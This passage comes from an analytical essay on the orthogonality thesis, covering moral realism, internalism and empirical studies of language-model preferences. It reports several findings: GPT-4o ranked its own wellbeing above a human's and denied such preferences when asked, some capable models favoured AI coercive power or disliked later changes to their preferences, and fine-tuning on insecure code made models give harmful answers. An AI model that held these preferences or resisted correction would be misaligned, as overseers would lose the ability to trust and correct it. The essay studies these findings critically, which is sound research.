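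3. A mind that discovered it would be moved to act on it.

Dung credits a version of this argument to Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that they are all true, but admits that if they are, most of his own reasoning about paperclip maximisers fails.

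The first premise is controversial among philosophers, but Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted moral realism or leaned towards it. The premise alone doesn't show that a highly intelligent system would give up a worthless goal, since a moral truth wouldn't change what a machine did unless the machine discovered it and was motivated by it.

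Defenders of the second premise usually compare value with mathematics. An AI that could take over the world would certainly know calculus. If it can discover truths about numbers, which it can't see or touch, they ask why it couldn't also discover truths about value. A realist may add that evolution shaped people to survive and breed, yet people have used their general ability to reason to see that it is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. Training a machine to make paperclips might similarly give it a general ability to reason, which it could use to discover truths about value.

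However, a mathematical mistake tends to lead to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, and the paperclip maker would soon notice. Caligula's opinion of torture leads to neither. If moral mistakes needn't involve incoherence or spoil anyone's plans, more intelligence may only help Caligula refine the opinion he started with. The realist can answer that reasoning sometimes also lets people see a truth they had missed. That may be so, but if Street is right about how we came to dread pain, our certainty about future Tuesdays is a poor example of this.

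Dung also reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. This is some evidence that intelligence helps people see moral truths. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, and would have had an urgent reason to leave whatever their views on ethics. Scientists also start out with much the same sympathies as other people, and a paperclip maximiser needn't have any.

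The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the hardest to defend. That premise relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In the same survey, only about 41 per cent of the specialists accepted or leaned towards this view. Many internalists apply it only to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one.

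Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism wouldn't reassure us. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call right. They could say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so their view doesn't rule out such a machine.

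A realist might say instead that a fully rational mind would be moved by what it knew, just as a fully rational man would care about pain on future Tuesdays. But Parfit's man already has the facts and can plan well, so his case gives no reason to think that a better planner would stop being indifferent. The realist needs a separate argument that enough skill at prediction and planning also produces this further kind of rationality.

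Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that people would be safe. *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, describes machines that discover a cosmic purpose in which human beings don't matter. Häggström recalls a similar possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If pleasure is all that matters, a moral machine might convert everything, including inefficient human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. The blog post adds that trying to build a friendly machine might make things worse. To look after us reliably, the machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer, so it would have to be a rational agent. If Kantians are right that the values of rational agents converge, it could then reason its way to values other than the friendly ones we gave it.

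There may also be a middle position between intelligent systems being able to hold any goal and all of them converging on the same one. Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that a system that kept revising its goals might settle on one of a limited number, depending on where it started. Designers would then have to make sure it started from the right place.

### Does intelligence need values in order to work?

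*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, connects intelligence with values without assuming any moral truths. It argues that natural selection has given animals internal checks that reject bad choices before they prove fatal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Similar checks direct an animal's attention to dangers and opportunities, so that it largely ignores the background.

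The paper argues that any intelligence needs a filter like this because there is too much to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, too many for any computer to examine. Outside a game, there is no limit to what might happen next. A machine that judged everything by one fixed goal would have to work out the consequences of every possible step, and would never finish. If this is right, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is physically impossible, which counts against the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what could exist.

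But AlphaZero doesn't examine every possible game either. It has learned to estimate which positions are promising and concentrates on those. These estimates guide its search roughly as a bitter taste guides an animal, but they all serve the single end of winning. So a planner may need many instrumental values to know where to look and still have only one ultimate end. A defender of the paper could reply that such shortcuts work in chess because the rules never change, and that they don't carry over easily to other problems. That makes a general planner difficult to build, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts must include further ultimate ends.

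The claim about evolution also doesn't apply directly to machines that people design. The paper says that AI has no inherent values, since it doesn't have to keep itself alive and people look after its electricity supply. It extends the argument to large language models, which learn by predicting text, on the grounds that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. On this view, a model asked to design a system to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation of the text.

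"Never" seems too strong, because people also write about murderers, and a model that predicts text well should be able to continue a villain's speech as well as a sermon. If these systems get their values from the text they are trained on and from later training, changing either could give them different values. The argument would then be about how people have built one kind of AI, and would not settle what other kinds they could build.

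The paper considers a developer who forces a system to maximise a single utility function. It predicts that the system would be less flexible and less creative, and therefore less intelligent, even in pursuing its own goal. If so, high intelligence would be incompatible with caring only about paperclips. But this would be because the system had only one goal, not because the goal was worthless. A machine devoted solely to relieving toothache would be limited in the same way.

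## What goals do present AI systems have, and do they depend on capability?

The factory program's builders wrote down its goal as a column of utilities, so anyone can look it up. Large language models have no such column; developers train them to predict text and then reward them for good answers, and researchers have to work out what the models end up aiming at, if anything. So before asking whether more capable models have different goals, we need to know what makes something a model's goal.

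### From thermostats to language models

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Few people would say that the thermostat has beliefs and desires, and Chalmers's account doesn't require it to. He calls its states generalised propositional attitudes. They help to explain what a system does, as beliefs and desires do, but a system can have them without having a mind.

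Chalmers argues that we need to identify a system's attitudes, not just the concepts it is using. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a machine, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if they find a complete thought, such as "banks often refuse loans to this group", the machine might believe it or might be trying to bring it about.

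One way to tell these apart is what Chalmers calls the belief-desire-action principle. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers thinks this is probably part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so we can expect it to hold even for an AI whose psychology is otherwise unlike ours. But the principle can't settle every case, because different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same actions, as Lewis's exchange argument showed.

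Researchers can also examine an AI's internal activity. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, they trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed this activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the network represents the board.

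A probe for goals is harder to build because its training examples are harder to label. The researchers could label examples for the Othello probe by checking whether the tile was black. To label examples for a probe that detects the goal of making paperclips, they would need to know already whether the system was aiming at paperclips, which is what they want to find out. They could read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, but Chalmers warns that this reasoning is often inaccurate about why a model gave its answer.

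Language models are also unstable in a way that thermostats aren't. A model may reverse its verdict on an issue when someone rewords the question. Chalmers suggests that such a model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. The same presumably goes for goals. If a model prefers A under one wording and B under another, there may be no fact about which it wants.

### Could a machine really want paperclips?

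On Lewis's theory, a machine has whatever desires the best interpretation assigns to it. That interpretation has to fit what the machine does and would do and, where possible, include no bizarre desires.

Suppose a very capable planner has been running factories for years and makes paperclips whenever it gets the chance. Perhaps it wants to please its owners and believes that they like paperclips, but it carries on after we give it excellent evidence that they are sick of them. Perhaps it wants money, but it carries on when the price of paperclips falls to zero. Each test makes a more ordinary interpretation less plausible. We could still attribute some hidden further aim to it, as we could to the mud collector, but only by also attributing to it a belief for which it has no evidence. After enough tests, the best interpretation is that it wants paperclips for their own sake. The evidence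 then overrides the presumption against bizarre desires, just as evidence that someone has resolved to quadd overrides the presumption that people intend to add.

The machine's structure can support this interpretation too. A file named "goal: paperclips" would prove little, because the machine would behave the same way if the programmer had named the file "happiness". Lewis judges a state by what it causes. So if the numbers in the file determine which plans the machine chooses, and it switches to making thumbtacks when someone edits them, it is hard to maintain that it only ever wanted to please its owners.

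It is less clear which kind we should use to interpret a machine's states. Lewis interprets a state by what it typically does in members of the subject's kind. As Elliott explains, these include merely possible members, if their anatomy and the laws of nature are similar enough. Karl's kind is humankind, but a machine's kind might be all planning programs or just the copies of one program.

Whether we interpret a system alone or by the standard of its kind can affect which desires we attribute to it. Suppose one of a thousand copies of version 2 of the factory program, which cares mostly about the river, has a damaged chip. The state that makes the other copies mend the tank makes this one run the factory at full speed. If we judge it by the standard of its kind, we might say that it wants a clean river and keeps poisoning it by mistake. If we interpret it alone, we would probably say that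 it doesn't care about the river. Similarly, wanting paperclips is bizarre by human standards but normal among paperclip maximisers.

Chalmers considers the related worry that what it is to believe or desire something may depend on details of human psychology, so that Martians and AI systems could do neither. He doubts that the ordinary words are so restrictive, but says that if they are, we can define broader attitudes that machines can have. This seems right, because the damaged copy poisons the river whatever we say it wants. If we decided that no machine could want paperclips, we would only need another word for the state that makes a machine produce them. Lewis's limit therefore affects what we call a system's desires without changing what the system can do.

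The limit could still mislead people who test AI systems. Interpretations that fit equally well in Lewis's sense agree about what the machine would do in every situation, but testers see only a few situations and have to guess the rest. They may assume, as they would with a person, that a system that has been sensible in a thousand conversations doesn't want anything very strange. That assumption comes from our experience of people, and we have much less reason to rely on it with machines.

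### Ranking five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models favour. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

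They then looked for utilities that would predict these probabilities. Their method treats the utility of each outcome as varying at random around an average. If μ(x) is the average for outcome x and σ²(x) is its variance, then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a gap into a probability. If the utility of receiving a kayak averages 1.5 and that of a horse averages 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time. If a model's choices followed no consistent pattern, no set of utilities would predict them well.

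The more capable a model was, the better utilities predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes produced cyclic preferences like the academic's over the three contracts. More capable models also assigned each gamble a utility closer to its expected utility.

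The researchers also found signs of instrumental ends. In 20 small scenarios where one situation led to another with a certain probability, larger models valued the earlier situations more closely in line with what they led to. But this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work lower the chance of promotion. This may be because the models had learned which things people usually value as means, and weren't working it out from the probabilities they were given.

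One result doesn't fit the idea that models become more rational as they become more capable. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, GPT-4o discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, and more capable models followed such a curve more closely. The curve has the same general shape for the woman who would pay to exchange one delayed reward for another and later pay to exchange them back. But the experiment always compared money now with money later, so it didn't test whether the models would reverse their choices as she did.

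Consistency doesn't tell us what a model favours, since the mud collector is consistent too. To find that out, the researchers fitted a curve for the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Suppose that *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Then one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

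These results are disturbing, but an exchange rate of ten to one needn't reflect a strong preference. If *a* were 0.1, a gap of 0.23 in *b* would produce it. With variances that add up to 1, a model with that gap would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59 per cent of the time.

More reassuringly, the researchers found that models with greater capability were generally more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. But the more capable models also disliked outcomes in which their own preferences, especially their strongest ones, would later reverse. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that intelligent systems will try to keep their ultimate ends, but the researchers say it doesn't show that present models resist being changed.

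### Do the preferences survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether trivial changes affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and renamed the options. They also placed the question after long stretches of software code. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities correlated strongly across these variations.

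The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to choose. Their evidence is that utilities predict a model's choices better when such answers are treated as ties. That is plausible, but the averaging would also produce a tie if the model had no attitude to either outcome.

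Later work has found similar effects in other tests. Social value orientation measures how much weight someone gives to other people's payoffs as well as their own. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation* (2026) reports that the models it tested scored higher on average when they had to predict another participant's choice than when they chose for themselves. When the researchers reversed the order of the nine options, the average score fell for GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemma-4-31B but rose for GPT-5.4.

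Surveys that aim to show which culture's values a model shares assume that the result reflects the model and not the design of the survey. They also assume that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested these assumptions and concluded that the surveys have significant limitations.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that wording and order also change people's moral judgements, and that nobody has settled whether they change those of language models more. So sensitivity to wording can't by itself show that models have no values, unless we accept that it shows the same about people.

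A more demanding test changes the outcomes, not just the wording. Suppose a model prefers a new hospital to a new library, and a hospital with an emergency department to one without. It should then prefer the better hospital to the library, and if it chooses the library, its preferences form a cycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) retested some of the statements from *Utility Engineering* this way. With the help of Claude Opus 4.6, they wrote three better and three worse versions of each statement to form a seven-rung ladder. They kept 100 ladders that passed their checks.

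They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose each rung at least as often as the one below it. A model passed on a given ladder and fixed statement only if the rate at which it chose the rung never fell going up the ladder. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed, with the smallest first.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
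|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, so coherence didn't simply rise with size. Letting a model reason before it answered made more difference than its size, since the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it.

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. It also depends partly on a judgement about what is worth wanting, because human reviewers and another model, GPT-5.5, checked which rungs were better. A model that consistently preferred the rungs they considered worse would fail, even though its preferences contained no cycle. Ajayi and colleagues also asked each model to compare the rungs with one another, which helps to distinguish this case from one where a model fails by its own standards. A model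 fails in this second way if it agrees that one hospital is better than another but chooses the better one over the library less often.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who compared models ranging from very small to very large. Coherence could rise over that range and then level off among more capable models like the GPT-5.4 family. A single set of utilities can also predict most of a model's choices even if it puts a few neighbouring outcomes in the wrong order.

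A language model's preferences may be better described by several rankings than by one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) claims that several rankings predict those preferences more accurately. The researchers varied their questions partly by telling the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. Ajayi and colleagues mention the related idea that a language model is more like a great many possible characters than one person. If so, a ranking may belong to the character the model is playing, and another prompt may bring out a character with different preferences.

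### Would a model work for what it prefers?

Even a stable ranking might not amount to a set of goals. Anscombe was interested in the kind of wanting that shows in trying to get what is wanted, and choosing between A and B on a questionnaire hardly counts as trying to get either one.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether language models do better work when it leads to outcomes they prefer. The researchers first worked out how each model ranked various outcomes, then gave it tasks whose consequence was an outcome it ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the finished work without knowing which consequence applied. The models didn't produce better work for outcomes they ranked high. They were able to vary the quality of their work, since direct instructions about effort changed it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

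By the belief-desire-action principle, this counts against treating the rankings as desires. They look more like opinions about which outcomes would be better, and a person can hold such opinions without acting on them. A defender could reply that the models may not have believed the consequences would follow, in which case even a strong desire wouldn't have affected their work.

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that their rankings carry over to questions that don't offer two options to choose between. But the models were still answering questions rather than acting on their rankings.

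### Training on insecure code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues took well-behaved models and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on examples of an assistant supplying computer code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

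In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so training on code isn't enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code with an educational purpose didn't have it either, so the flaws themselves aren't enough. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples supplied bad code without a good reason.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes what happened as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Another explanation is that the model learned to play a careless or hostile character and then played it everywhere. Ajayi and colleagues say that character has become a leading explanation of good and bad behaviour in language models. It would explain the result of the educational control, because a teacher who shows students insecure code isn't a bad character. If the explanation is erosion, we still need to know why the educational examples didn't erode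 the safety training too.

Fine-tuning of this kind isn't meant to change a model's intelligence, so the experiment suggests that two models with roughly the same abilities can behave very differently, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. But it also suggests that, in practice, developers can't choose each of a model's aims separately, because training a model to write insecure code also made it unpleasant in other ways.

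### Do capable models come to favour the same things?

Mazeika and colleagues also represented each model's utilities as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of models. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built them. The researchers call this utility convergence.

The models seem to have been converging partly on values that few people would call true, which weakens any support their convergence might give to the view that intelligence leads to the truth about value. On questions about US policy, most of them clustered together politically, and GPT-4o, one of the more capable models, was the one that valued lives in different countries so differently.

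Mazeika and colleagues suspect a simpler cause: companies train their models on largely the same text. If every surgeon in a city learned from the same teacher, the best students would probably operate most like the teacher, and therefore most like one another, even in habits that served no purpose. Their similarity wouldn't show that skilled surgeons develop those habits whoever teaches them. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on very different collections of text. If the larger ones still grew more alike, shared text couldn't be the whole explanation.

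Even a perfect correlation between capability and decent values in the models studied wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what agents are possible. These models are a tiny and unusual sample of possible agents. They all learned from human writing, and their developers all wanted to sell or release a helpful assistant, so a brilliant paperclip maximiser could still be possible. Finding no correlation wouldn't prove the thesis either, because the models might have varied only among fairly ordinary goals. One working example of a brilliant paperclip maximiser would prove the weak version of the thesis.

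These studies do bear on a practical version of the thesis, that with current methods developers can change what a system favours without much changing what it can do, and that greater capability won't correct its goals for them. Mazeika and colleagues tested the first part on a small scale. They used a language model to simulate a panel of American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and recorded how the panel voted on pairs of outcomes. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,196 of these questions. On other questions, its agreement with the panel's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In open questions, it still chose its highest-ranked option nearly as often as before, 30.0 per cent of the time compared with 36.6 per cent.

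This shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences fairly easily. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small model, and it already agreed with the panel on most questions. A more informative experiment would fine-tune models of several sizes towards a goal that people find pointless, check that their other abilities remained intact, and test whether the larger ones were harder to change or more likely to drift back. It would also need to check whether the models worked towards the goal, not just whether they chose it on a questionnaire.

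Mazeika and colleagues found that some of the more capable models still tended to favour outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. This is some evidence that greater capability doesn't reliably correct a model's preferences, but it doesn't show whether those models favoured power for its own sake.
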